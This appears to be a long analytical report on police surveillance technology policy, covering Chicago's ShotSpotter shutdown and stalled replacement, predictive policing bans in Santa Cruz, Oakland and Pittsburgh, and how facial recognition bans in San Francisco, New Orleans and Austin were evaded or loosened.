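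Johnson has made a stronger claim than the inspector general did. The inspector general found that police data did not show ShotSpotter to be effective at producing evidence of gun crime. Before the 2026 referendum, Johnson said that the office's reports all "indicated that it was an ineffective tool" and that ShotSpotter did not lead to arrests and convictions. Hecke (2026), in *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*, cited police and court records of cases in which alerts had helped officers arrest shooters and secure evidence. Hecke's outlet, the local crime news site CWB Chicago, is sharply critical of Johnson, but even a few such cases disprove a claim that the system led to no arrests.

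### What happened after the shutdown

Johnson had promised during his 2023 mayoral campaign to end the contract. He argued that ShotSpotter concentrated surveillance and aggressive policing in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and called it "walkie-talkies on a stick". The city stopped using the system in September 2024, after the Democratic National Convention, although most council members had urged him to keep it at least until a replacement was running. Much of his support on the council came from members whose wards had never had the sensors, including some of the safest and richest wards in the city (Hecke, 2026, *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection ‘pilot’*).

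Opponents of removing the system had warned of slower responses and more deaths. In 2025, the first full year without it, homicides fell by about 29 percent to their lowest level in 60 years, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Rob Vargas, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, calculated that they fell by about 32 percent in the 12 areas that had lost their sensors. If removing the sensors had caused a large rise in deaths, those areas should have had a worse trend than the rest of the city, and they didn't. A smaller effect could still be hidden in a fall that large, which had many possible causes and coincided with falling homicides across the country.

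Johnson also claimed that police responded faster in every neighbourhood that had lost ShotSpotter. He based this on a study by Vargas that compared the six months before and after the shutdown. But the study left out responses to gunshots, which ShotSpotter was supposed to speed up, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026). Vargas told council members that one before-and-after comparison could not show the shutdown caused the change. He added that "the predicted catastrophe of slower response times and more death did not arrive".

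Other calls might get a faster response without the system because officers would have fewer alerts to answer. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares used ShotSpotter's gradual spread across Chicago's police districts to estimate its effect on response times for urgent 911 calls. Once a district had the system, officers arrived nearly two minutes later on average. The delays were worst when few officers were on duty or alerts were frequent, which suggests that the alerts were taking officers away from other emergencies. The design is stronger than Vargas's because districts got the system at different times, so a single citywide change is less likely to explain the result.

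The main evidence on the other side is a count kept by CWB Chicago. By November 2026 it had identified 98 shootings since the shutdown in which the victim seemed to have waited a long time for help, all in areas ShotSpotter used to cover. Sometimes nobody had called 911, and sometimes callers could not say where the victim was. Hecke reported that 61 percent of these victims died, compared with about 21 percent of everyone shot in the city in 2026.

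That comparison exaggerates the harm. A victim who dies on the spot cannot call for help, so the cases where nobody called will include many people whom a faster ambulance could not have saved. CWB Chicago also gives no matching count for the years when the sensors were on, and some victims waited then too. If each case involved one victim, and faster help would have cut their death rate to 21 percent, about 40 more people would have survived over the 25 months. The true number is probably much lower, but it could be above zero, and a citywide fall in homicides cannot rule that out. A better test would compare how many shooting victims died before and after the shutdown, in areas with and without sensors, while accounting for the location and severity of their wounds.

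### The stalled replacement

When Johnson ended ShotSpotter, he promised that any replacement would cover every neighbourhood. Nine companies bid, including SoundThinking. In November 2025 the city's public safety administration told the council that it had reviewed the bids and sent a recommendation to the chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, whose office awards contracts. *Nearly a year later, Chicago still hasn't chosen a ShotSpotter successor* (Buganski, 2026) reported that by June 2026 there was still no contract, and families affected by gun violence were demanding action. Some of Johnson's allies on the council doubted that the city needed the technology at all. One of them, Rosanna Rodríguez-Sánchez, asked her colleagues to decide what they wanted the technology to do and whether anyone had proved that it did that.

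On 20 October 2026, shortly before a council committee met to consider an ordinance to force a decision, Roberts sent its chair a letter announcing a pilot in six police districts within two weeks. All six were on the South and West Sides and had used ShotSpotter before. Nobody from the administration came to the hearing. The following week, the interim police superintendent, Fred Waller, said he wished he knew more about the plan.

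Roberts wrote that a pilot would let the city check vendors' claims under real conditions before investing long-term. That is a sensible aim, and a pilot would have been a good idea in 2017, given how little anyone had learned from seven years of ShotSpotter. But the city had already assessed nine bids, and the announcement came just before the hearing. Several council members concluded that the pilot was a way to delay a citywide contract.

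Two weeks later, on 3 November, voters answered a non-binding question that Alderman Marty Quinn had put on the ballot, asking whether Chicago should "restart the use of gunshot detection technology". The question described this as technology that "informs first responders when gunshots are detected". About 447,000 people voted yes, a little over 72 percent in the late-night count, according to Hecke (2026), in *Gunshot detection wins overwhelming support in Chicago*. Johnson had won the mayoralty with about 128,000 fewer votes. San Diego's vote that month went against licence plate readers.

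The wording helped the yes side by describing what the technology is supposed to do and leaving out the cost, the false alarms and the police stops. Opinions were more mixed in a poll that included questions about these drawbacks. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,108 adults in September for WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026).

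| A gunshot detection system would be likely to... | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| let officers respond more quickly to gun violence | 69% |
| send police to incidents where nobody had fired a gun | 59% |
| reduce crimes committed with guns | 52% |
| increase unjustified arrests | 52% |

The margin of error was 4.1 points, so neither 52 percent figure establishes a majority. Still, many people must have expected both faster responses and false alarms. Someone who expects half the alerts to be false may reasonably want the detector for the real ones.

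Black and Latino respondents, and people on the South, West and Southwest Sides, were more likely to support the technology and less worried about its side effects than white respondents and people on the North and Northwest Sides. This makes it hard for Johnson, who presented the shutdown as a protection for Black and Latino neighbourhoods, to claim to speak for the places where the sensors used to be. His concern about police stops could still be valid, because a majority of a neighbourhood can support a system whose harms fall mainly on a few of its young men.

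On 10 November Roberts told the council that she had halted the pilot and would change it to test products from several companies. One candidate is ZeroEyes, whose AI scans images from existing security cameras for visible guns. A ZeroEyes executive told Focal News that talks with the city were fairly advanced and that the product could complement a gunshot detector (*Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection*, 2026). If the city buys both, it will have more AI surveillance than it had before the dispute over ShotSpotter.

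Lum (2026), in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, reported that the council voted on 18 November to give Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. Roberts can meet the deadline, which falls around 18 December, with an explanation, so the vote puts pressure on Mayor Johnson but doesn't guarantee a purchase. Mayors in Denver and Troy used their control over contracts to keep cameras running after their councils had turned against the cameras. Johnson has used the same control to keep a system off. He may lose that control soon, because he faces an election on 23 February 2027.

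### Why only ShotSpotter had a constituency

When the Strategic Subject List ended, nobody outside the police could see any difference. If an intervention had prevented a shooting, the person it saved would not have known. Officers had little reason to miss the scores, which had not changed in more than two years of use. A university team had built the model with grant money, so there was no company with a sales force and a contract to defend.

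ShotSpotter sent officers a stream of alerts, each with a time and location, and some led them to a wounded person whom nobody had reported. After the shutdown, any victim found late could become a news story about the mayor's decision, and CWB Chicago kept a running total. The system's harms were much harder to notice. Someone who waited an extra two minutes for the police could not have known that an alert two streets away had caused the delay.

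Effectiveness had less to do with the end of either program than funding and an election did. The police kept the Strategic Subject List for three years after RAND published its evaluation, until the list lost its funding. The city kept ShotSpotter for three years after the inspector general's report, then ended the contract because a candidate who had promised to cancel it won an election.

Who made the decision probably mattered as well. The police ended the list themselves, so no officers were lobbying the council to overrule the mayor. Johnson ended ShotSpotter even though the police department wanted to keep it. He also promised a replacement, and so conceded that the city needed some kind of gunshot detector. His opponents have been able to demand that he keep his promise without proving that the old system worked.

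## Santa Cruz, Oakland and Pittsburgh: bans on predictive policing

Between June 2020 and January 2021, Santa Cruz, Pittsburgh and Oakland passed laws against predictive policing. None of their police departments was using it by then. Santa Cruz had stopped in 2017 and Pittsburgh in December 2019, and Oakland had decided in 2015 not to start. The laws therefore only set conditions for future use, and those conditions differ even though all three laws are called bans.

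### Santa Cruz

PredPol had its headquarters in Santa Cruz, and a former mayor, Ryan Coonerty, worked for the company until 2013. The police tried the software in 2011, when budgets were tight. According to Good Times' *Was It Racist?*, burglaries during the six-month pilot were 11 percent lower than in the six months before, but only 4 percent lower than in the same months a year earlier. The second comparison is fairer because burglary can vary with the season. In a city the size of Santa Cruz, a 4 percent change could easily be chance.

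Accounts differ on how the Santa Cruz police stopped using PredPol. According to a city staff report, they stopped shortly after Andy Mills became chief in 2017, but Mills said in 2018 that he had built the software into his neighbourhood policing. A sergeant later told him that many officers had more or less given it up before he arrived because they didn't feel it was working. Mills gave another reason in the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*. He said that the department had used the forecasts "to do purely enforcement" and that this led to conflict with residents.

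Santa Cruz Mayor Justin Cummings and two other council members proposed a ban in January 2020. The council approved it unanimously on 23 June, a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and scheduled a final vote for August. The *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) forbids city departments to obtain or use predictive policing technology unless the council first approves it by resolution. To approve it, the council must find that the technology "meets scientifically validated and peer reviewed research", protects everyone's civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias".

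PredPol supported this text. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told the Los Angeles Times that any agency using technology should check that it does not lead to racially unequal outcomes. He was confident that PredPol would pass, and he told Good Times that he didn't consider the measure a ban. The company had little to lose, since the police had stopped using its product years earlier. It could even have gained, because it could show the council its Los Angeles experiment.

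Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), called the ban "ironclad" because lifting it would take public legislation and a finding on bias. That seems too strong, because the ordinance doesn't define bias, name a test or require an outside expert. A council majority that wanted the software could make the finding itself.

### Oakland

In January 2015 Tim Birch, head of research and planning at the Oakland Police Department, persuaded the mayor to set aside $150,000 for two years of PredPol, a predictive policing program. The assistant chief, Paul Figueroa, thought it would reduce public trust in the police in a city with a long history of police misconduct. Birch came to agree with him and withdrew the request by April. He told Motherboard that the software might reduce crime but that the unintended consequences would be worse.

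Almost six years later, the council banned predictive policing by amending the surveillance ordinance it had passed in 2018. That ordinance grew out of a dispute over the Domain Awareness Center, a planned surveillance hub. According to CityLab (2019), emails revealed that the center's real purpose was to spy on protesters, and the city scaled it back. A temporary committee then recommended a permanent watchdog. The council created the Privacy Advisory Commission in December 2015, and the commission drafted the ordinance with city staff.

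Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the process for any new surveillance technology:

1. Before applying for a grant or inviting proposals from companies, city staff notify the commission's chair, who puts the plan on the next meeting's agenda.
2. Staff publish an impact report. It covers how the technology works, what it costs, whether it could discriminate, what the alternatives are and how it has performed elsewhere.
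3. Staff also write a use policy, which is legally enforceable. It says who may use the technology and for what, how long they may keep the data, and who else may see it.
4. The commission advises the council to adopt, change or reject the policy. If it gives no advice within 90 days, staff can go to the council anyway.
5. The council votes in public. To approve, it must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the plan safeguards civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
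6. Staff report every year on how they used the technology, whom they shared data with and whether it worked. The council then repeats its weighing of costs and benefits, and if the technology fails, its use must stop.
7. Anyone can sue to enforce the ordinance. People whom the city surveils unlawfully can recover at least $1,000, or $100 for each day of the violation if that comes to more, and the city pays the legal costs of those who win.

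The council's vote also covers donations and free technology. A gift like the Palantir software the Los Angeles police received in 2007 would need approval in Oakland. There are exceptions for emergencies and events of 10,000 people or more, and police may keep using older technology until the council votes on it. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), lists 19 American jurisdictions with laws on police surveillance technology. Some are much weaker than Oakland's, and New York's doesn't require council approval.

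Most of Oakland's surveillance ordinance lets the council approve a technology, but one clause bans predictive policing outright, so the council would have to change the law before the police could use it. EFF described Oakland as the first city to put such a ban inside a broader surveillance ordinance. The ordinance's definition of predictive policing leaves a large gap because it excludes algorithms "used solely to visualize, chart, or map past criminal activity". Commanders can still map last year's robberies and send patrols to the clusters.

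### Pittsburgh

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Pittsburgh's system, and the police got it for free. *CMU: Confront Racist Policing in Our Community*, a petition from June 2020, put the system's foundation funding at $600,000. The pilot began in one police zone in February 2017 and reached all six by October. The public learned of it only in October 2018, according to the timeline in *The Fall of an Algorithm* by Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), a study of 40 campaigns against algorithms.

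The petition's claim that the university and police had deployed the system "covertly" is slightly exaggerated. *Can Predictive Policing Prevent Crime Before It Happens?*, an article republished by New America, had named Homewood as the first neighbourhood before the pilot began, and the university announced the model on its own website. But the city held no public hearing. A free research project probably gave the council nothing to vote on, and vendors exploit the same gap by offering free trials.

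Students filed public records requests about the project, and a coalition formed against it in June 2020. On the day the petition came out, the university updated its website to say that the project had ended the previous December. On 16 June Mayor Bill Peduto wrote to a University of Pittsburgh task force on algorithms, which had warned him about the system. Route Fifty's *One City Rejected a Policing Algorithm* (2020) reported that the police would not restart it and that Peduto suggested sending social workers to the hot spots instead. The project had stopped six months before the June protests, but they probably helped to prevent its return.

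Pittsburgh gave up a system with better evidence than PredPol had in daily use. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) describes a year-long experiment that began in November 2017. The experiment divided the city into squares 500 feet wide and split each police zone into two halves. Every week, officers received the predicted hot spots for only one half, and the halves then swapped. Hot spots that officers knew about had 25.3 percent fewer homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults than those they weren't told about. The university counted four arrests in 20,000 patrols.

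That percentage comes from a difference of only 24 crimes, in a year when the city had 1,461 of these offences. The researchers were also testing their own system. They compared hot spots with many patrols to hot spots with few, so they tested the patrols more than the forecasts, and only foot patrols made a clear difference.

The model had two parts. A neural network identified temporary hot spots, where crime was flaring up. For chronic hot spots, the most accurate of the ten methods the researchers tried was a simple average of the past 12 months' violent crime. Patrols in the chronic hot spots prevented more crimes in total, so a city could keep much of the benefit by calculating this average in a spreadsheet and sending officers out on foot, which Oakland's ban appears to allow.

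Pittsburgh's council passed its law on 22 September 2020, with eight votes in favour and one abstention. The sponsor, Corey O'Connor, acknowledged that the city was not using the technology. Under the law, the council may approve predictive policing if it finds no bias and no risk to civil rights. PublicSource reported that the public safety director can also authorise it for up to 90 days in an emergency. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the bill, said it "does not ban predictive policing". He had wanted a real ban and called this one a "Pinocchio bill". His account is closer to the truth than that of Johnson and colleagues, who call the law a permanent ban.

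### The feedback loop

Supporters of all three laws argued that a feedback loop would keep sending police back to the places they already patrolled most.

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime. Police have patrolled A more, so they have recorded 60 offences there and 40 in B. The department has ten patrols, and each finds five offences a month wherever it goes. The table shows A's share of all recorded crime under three arrangements. In the third, victims in each district also report 30 crimes a month.

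| | Patrols divided in proportion to records | All patrols sent to the district with more records | All patrols sent there, plus victim reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After 1 month | 60% | 73% | 67% |
| After 2 months | 60% | 80% | 69% |
| After 3 months | 60% | 84% | 70% |

A's true share of offences is 50 percent throughout. When the department divides its patrols in proportion to the records, six go to A and find 30 offences while four go to B and find 20, so the original error never shrinks. When all ten go to A, the error grows every month. PredPol marked only the highest-ranked boxes, which is closer to sending all ten patrols to A. Victim reports slow the growth, and in this example A's share of the records would level off at about 73 percent.

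Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) applied PredPol's published algorithm to Oakland's drug crime records from 2010. For comparison, they used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each area. The recorded crimes were heavily concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, and the algorithm would have sent police mostly to poorer neighbourhoods with many residents of colour. They also simulated police finding extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the algorithm then recommended those places more strongly.

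Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the result mathematically. They imagined an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two districts. They draw a ball at random to choose where police go that day, and if police find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. If one district has even slightly more crime, its colour eventually takes over almost the whole urn, and police hardly ever visit the other district. They proposed giving less weight to crimes found on patrol in the places police visit most. Victim reports weaken the loop but do not remove it without such a correction.

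### Does the argument apply to PredPol?

PredPol replied mainly that it never used data on arrests or drug crimes. It forecast offences such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report. The Markup (2021) also noted that Lum and Isaac's study did not involve the company's actual predictions. PredPol's founders accepted that a feedback loop based on reported crime "may be possible", but Brantingham and colleagues argued that it would lead police towards places where residents were calling for help.

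This is a good reply for burglary. Officers on patrol rarely discover a burglary that would otherwise go unreported, so extra patrols add few records. If the patrols in the example added none, A's share would drift back towards 50 percent. Oakland's ordinance justifies its ban on the grounds that predictive policing "uses arrest data", but according to the company, the product the city had nearly bought did not.

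Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that victims' reports are uneven too. If A's residents reported 30 crimes a month and B's only 20, a system using only those reports would settle on 60 percent for A, even though crime was equal. Zach Friend, a former Santa Cruz police analyst, told Good Times that people in the upper Westside are more likely to report a crime than people in Beach Flats, where he suggested that relations with the police might discourage reporting. If he is right, software trained on those reports would send too few patrols to Beach Flats, the opposite of what campaigners feared.

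Victim reports can also contain simple errors. Hagerstown's police dropped their $15,000-a-year forecasting software in 2018 after a study found that crimes reported at a police station had skewed the predictions, according to NACDL. Presumably the records listed the station as the location of those crimes.

How officers behave in the predicted places may matter more than any of this. In 2012 a Santa Cruz deputy chief compared visiting a PredPol box to "hunting". Accurate forecasts would not have protected residents from officers who saw their work that way. Pittsburgh's police, by contrast, made almost no arrests on their hot spot patrols. The feedback loop is a strong reason to keep arrests and drug offences out of forecasting software, but a weaker reason to ban software that predicts burglary. Figueroa's objection in Oakland was about public trust, and it holds even if the forecasts are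 accurate.

### What the bans changed

The bans did not reduce anyone's use of the software. Several police departments in cities without a ban also gave up PredPol, which they thought did little for them. Milpitas left one year into a three-year contract, and Richmond ended its contract halfway through because it saw no measurable effect on crime. Mountain View spent more than $60,000 over five years and called the results mixed.

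The laws changed who can bring predictive policing back. Before them, a new police chief in Santa Cruz could have resumed using the software, and another free university project could have started in Pittsburgh without a vote. Both now need city council approval, unless Pittsburgh's emergency exception applies. This requirement is a modest obstacle, but it would at least make the decision public.

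Santa Cruz's ban was still in the city code, unamended, in November 2025. The status of the Oakland and Pittsburgh laws is less certain. By about 2024 PublicSource was describing Pittsburgh's crime predictions as something from the past, but the city declined to release its internal policy on AI.

It is also hard to tell whether similar work has resumed under another name, because a crime analyst can do much of it without buying a special product. Mills described his own analyst's work as "predictive policing" in 2019, before the term became controversial. Santa Cruz's definition covers any software "used to predict information or trends about crime", which could include that analyst's spreadsheet if read literally.

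Pittsburgh has continued to buy other police technology. A draft of its 2020 law exempted gunshot detection. In 2021 the city signed a four-year, $8.3 million contract for the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, according to TribLive's *As Chicago abandons ShotSpotter, Pittsburgh plans to expand use*. The Atlas of Surveillance reports that the police also opened a control room in 2020 that combines ShotSpotter alerts with licence plate readers and a camera network.

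## San Francisco, New Orleans and Boston: what became of limits on facial recognition

Pittsburgh's 2020 law restricts both predictive policing and facial recognition, and Ricky Burgess thought the limits on facial recognition would also do little. He told his colleagues that the city was already using it through the state of Pennsylvania and that the bill was "simply for window dressing", as MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post. Pittsburgh's police say they don't use the technology. But according to NACDL, the law does not cover data the city can get from other government bodies, so a detective could apparently still ask the state police to search for a face.

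San Francisco, New Orleans and Boston passed stricter laws, which also forbid police to get face matches from others. San Francisco officers asked other agencies to run searches anyway, and voters later exempted police cameras and drones from the law. New Orleans loosened its ban after 19 months, and its police then received live alerts from a private camera network, which the rules did not allow. In Boston, the reported violations involve other surveillance tools that police used without the council's approval.

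### San Francisco's ban and the searches that followed

San Francisco's supervisors, who act as its city council, passed the ban in May 2019 by eight votes to one, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor who worried about "politicizing these decisions", cast the only vote against. The ban was pre-emptive. TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition* noted that the police had tested the technology between 2013 and 2017 but were not using it when the ban passed.

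San Francisco's ban covers only city departments. Shops, residents, and federal agencies at the airport and the port can still use facial recognition. The San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it. A department may own a device with built-in facial recognition that can't be removed, such as a phone with face unlock, as long as staff don't use that feature. It may also receive a match by accident, if it did not ask for the match and records the event in its annual report.

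The current text applies to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, it might not cover a search that another agency runs on its own computers. The police have not relied on this reading. In a January 2021 bulletin, the department told officers that getting results from "non-city entities" was also unlawful, with very narrow exceptions.

The San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the supervisors that two officers had made four requests to outside agencies in 2020 and 2021. Three went to a fusion center, an office where state and local police share intelligence, and one went to the police in neighbouring Daly City. The officers were investigating robberies, an assault and a stabbing. None of the requests produced a match. In the stabbing case, a colleague recognised the suspect from an ordinary police alert about ten days later.

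One of the two officers may not have known the rule. That officer made the requests in May 2020, and the department held no training on the ban until September 2020, 14 months after it took effect. The other officer is harder to excuse because he or she asked for searches in June 2021, five months after the bulletin.

Internal or civilian investigators examined all four requests. The supervisors then voted nine to none to accept the department's report, in a resolution that mentioned its plans for better training. A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests had violated the ordinance but would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone. The department itself faced no consequences from the city.

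In at least one San Francisco case, another agency did find a match. In 2020 the police charged a man with illegally firing a gun after a facial recognition lead from the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the Bay Area's fusion center, had identified him. The police said they had not asked for the search and had identified him by other means. The center's director, Mike Sena, told MacMillan that his analysts always send out a lead when they get a hit, and that they would not "just sit on" one that pointed to a murder suspect.

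Sena's position is understandable, but it leaves a large gap in the ban. An officer who receives a match without asking for it breaks no law, provided the department logs it. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, believes that police exploited this gap by sending pictures of suspects to other departments, which could run a search and reply. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Outsiders have had trouble checking, and the city's public records appeals body ruled unanimously that the police had failed to respond properly to EFF's requests for documents about facial recognition and the fusion center. Secure Justice, the campaign group that counts cancelled Flock contracts, sued in 2024, arguing that officers had broken the ban more widely than the department admits (Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition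 use*).

Austin, Texas, shows that tighter wording would not have solved the problem. Its 2020 ban also covers information obtained from facial recognition, with an exception for imminent danger that needs the city manager's approval. Between May 2022 and January 2024, police in the suburb of Leander sent Austin officers the results of at least 13 face searches, at least six of which Austin officers had explicitly requested. Some appear to have produced matches, and prosecutors charged at least two of the men identified, one with aggravated assault and one over an armed robbery that he denies. The searches may have helped to solve serious crimes, which is why detectives wanted them. A police spokeswoman said that neither the department nor the city had authorised them, and promised a review after the Post found out.

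Violations like these are hard to discover, even in cities with strong laws, because investigators seldom mention facial recognition in their reports. They treat a match as a lead rather than evidence, so in most places prosecutors don't have to tell the defendant about it.

San Francisco's ban still had some effect. The police may not run face searches themselves, and officers who asked others to run them were investigated. In a city without a ban, the same requests would have been routine.

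### What Proposition E changed

The supervisors began giving police more access to cameras before the voters did. In September 2022 they voted 7–4 for a 15-month trial that let police watch private cameras live for up to 24 hours, with the owner's permission and a senior officer's approval. Police could use the feeds during life-threatening emergencies, at large events and in criminal investigations (Axios' *What your supervisor thinks about police surveillance*). The ban on facial recognition stayed in place during the trial, and under the San Francisco Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* (2022), officers could not use the technology on private cameras or any footage from them.

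Proposition E went further. Voters approved it in March 2024 by 120,529 votes to 102,288, about 54 percent in favor. The table shows how it changed the surveillance ordinance, which includes the facial recognition ban.

| | Before Proposition E | Since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New police surveillance technology | Supervisors had to approve a policy before police used it | Police can use it for up to a year before submitting a policy |
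| If the supervisors never vote | Police could not start | Police can carry on |
| Police cameras in public places, and police drones | Covered by the ordinance | Exempt |

The second row may matter most because delay, which used to keep a new product out, now leaves it in use. To stop it, supervisors must pass an ordinance against something officers have been using for months, which is much harder than declining to approve it.

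San Francisco's ban on facial recognition remains in the city code. But police cameras and drones are now exempt from the chapter that contains the ban, so the police could arguably add facial recognition to both. The local broadcaster KQED's voter guide, *Proposition E*, described the measure as allowing this. On its website, the police department still describes the technology as banned, with limited exceptions.

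Supporters argued that oversight was delaying useful technology. Mayor London Breed said that the Police Commission, a civilian body, had in some instances "gone too far" and that the city could have both reform and safety. Her office reported that property crime since September was down 30 percent from a year earlier and violent crime was down 4 percent, according to KQED. Voters may still have felt unsafe, since the figures had improved for only a few months after several bad years.

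The Proposition E result is a poor guide to opinion on facial recognition because the measure also loosened the rules on car chases and cut officers' paperwork, including the reports they must write after using force. Voters who wanted more officers on the street had to accept the surveillance changes as well. Mission Local found that the measure did best in wealthy districts such as Seacliff and the Marina but also won several poorer ones.

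### How San Francisco loosened its own checks

Some of the ordinance's problems predate Proposition E. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, found that 31 technologies already in use in 2019 still had no approved policy, although departments were supposed to submit those policies by the end of that year. The police owned 22 of the 31. The city had not put anyone in charge of checking whether departments obeyed the law, and the audit linked this to slow disclosure and to conflicts of interest in the handling of complaints.

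Besides wanting stricter rules, the auditors thought the ordinance wasted effort by requiring the same approval for every technology, however little it affected privacy. They preferred San Jose's system, where only high-risk uses go to the city council. Their criticism is reasonable, because supervisors who must approve dozens of harmless devices have less time for the dangerous ones.

In July 2026 the supervisors also weakened oversight by voting 7–4 for a 362-page ordinance that, among many other changes, cut audits of surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. The city attorney's office had worked with a Stanford University lab that used AI to find redundant rules. Mission Local (2026) reported that Supervisor Myrna Melgar relied on an AI model to understand what the ordinance changed. She agreed with the changes but voted no because the package combined too many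 of them. Jackie Fielder, who also voted no, called frequent audits crucial to civil liberties. An audit had just found the 31 missing policies, and on the new schedule a similar lapse could go unnoticed for years.

Anyone harmed by a violation of the ordinance can also sue the city, after giving it written notice and 30 days to fix the problem. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (October 2025) criticised Supervisor Matt Dorsey's attempt to limit this right. Dorsey complained about the cost of suits over a law he called "an onerous mess". Techdirt's *Hey, San Francisco, There Should Be Consequences When Police Spy Illegally* (2025) replied that the city had spent roughly $70 million between 2010 and 2023 settling other claims of police misconduct, and that compensating people for injuries is not a waste. The right to sue matters more in San Francisco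 because the city took no action against the police department when officers broke the ban.

San Francisco's original ban covered much, though unrequested matches bypassed it. Enforcement was its weak point from the start. Support for the wider ordinance then declined, first among voters and later among the supervisors.

### New Orleans bans a tool its police were using

New Orleans police were already using facial recognition when the city banned it. In November 2020 The Lens, a local news site, revealed that detectives were getting facial recognition searches from the FBI and the Louisiana State Police, although the city had for years denied using the technology. Emails showed a formal system for sending requests to the state. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he'd had "no idea we even had access".

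A month later the council passed a ban by six votes to one, with Jared Brossett against. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* describes four prohibited technologies:

- facial recognition
- predictive policing software
- software that searches video for people or vehicles by features such as clothing or colour
- cell-site simulators, which imitate phone masts to intercept data from nearby phones

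City officials could not use any of these, or information derived from them. The ban on facial recognition therefore reversed existing practice, since it should have ended the requests to the state and the FBI at once. The ban on predictive policing was closer to pre-emptive. Palantir had given the city free software that was supposed to identify the residents most likely to commit gun crimes, but it was no longer in use by 2018. The city had other programs with similar abilities, and it was unclear whether the law covered them.

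Ferguson wanted the council to wait until his department had written a policy. He said officers never made an arrest on a face match alone. He also compared the technology to publishing a suspect's photograph, which had sometimes led members of the public to identify the wrong person. The comparison is partly fair, but a search through millions of photographs is more likely than a newspaper appeal to find a stranger who looks like the suspect. By 2024, at least seven Americans had sued over wrongful arrests to which the technology had contributed.

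The ban was much narrower than its sponsor had intended. Councilman Jason Williams and a local campaign group, Eye on Surveillance, had drafted an ordinance requiring approval, oversight and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system. The final version dropped those requirements, along with a proposed ban on licence plate readers. New Orleans therefore prohibited certain tools but had no routine way to find out what its police were using.

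New Orleans's ban on facial recognition lasted 19 months. In July 2022, with violent crime surging, the council voted 4–2 to let police request face searches when investigating violent crimes. Mayor LaToya Cantrell and several civic groups supported the change, while privacy advocates opposed it, according to Police Magazine (2022). The vote also allowed cell-site simulators. It does not appear to have lifted the ban on predictive policing, a practice that had fewer defenders in the department.

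The following month the council voted 6-0 to add safeguards. The draft would have required a judge to approve each request before police could make it. Criminal court judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough, and the council removed the requirement, which left the police to apply the limits to themselves. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reported that the final ordinance only urges the court to agree to receive information about each use.

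### Project NOLA, a camera network the city never bought

In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that New Orleans police had been receiving live facial recognition alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. The system alerted officers when a camera matched a passer-by to someone on a watchlist. Project NOLA buys the cameras and decides where they go. It also keeps the watchlist and monitors the footage from an office on the University of New Orleans campus, according to Bolts. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, counted more than 200 cameras with facial recognition, at businesses and homes.

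The arrangement avoided the usual purchasing controls because the police bought nothing and had only an informal agreement. A surveillance ordinance like Oakland's would have covered free technology too, but the council had dropped the approval process from the 2020 draft. Public records laws do not apply to Project NOLA, so journalists and defence lawyers cannot demand its files as they could the city's.

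City law did apply once an alert reached an officer, because the rules limit the information police may use as well as what the city may own. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the alerts had violated the ordinance because it allowed facial recognition but not live recognition by a third party. Lagarde says he was open about his use of facial recognition from the start, but nobody in the city government was responsible for checking whether the arrangement complied with the law.

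San Francisco's ordinance is better designed for this situation. A department there needs approval for any agreement, even a spoken one, under which an outsider regularly supplies it with surveillance data. Proposition E has weakened this protection, because the police may now be able to start and then seek approval within a year. But the supervisors would still learn of the arrangement eventually.

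By the end of July 2025 the alerts had stopped, and the police were asking the council to legalise them. Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick told a council committee that "we have seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert" (Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*). Her argument has some force, since a live alert, unlike a search after the event, can lead officers to a wanted person who is still on the street. It is hard to say how often this happened, or how often officers stopped the wrong person, because the police have not published a full count of alerts, arrests and mistakes.

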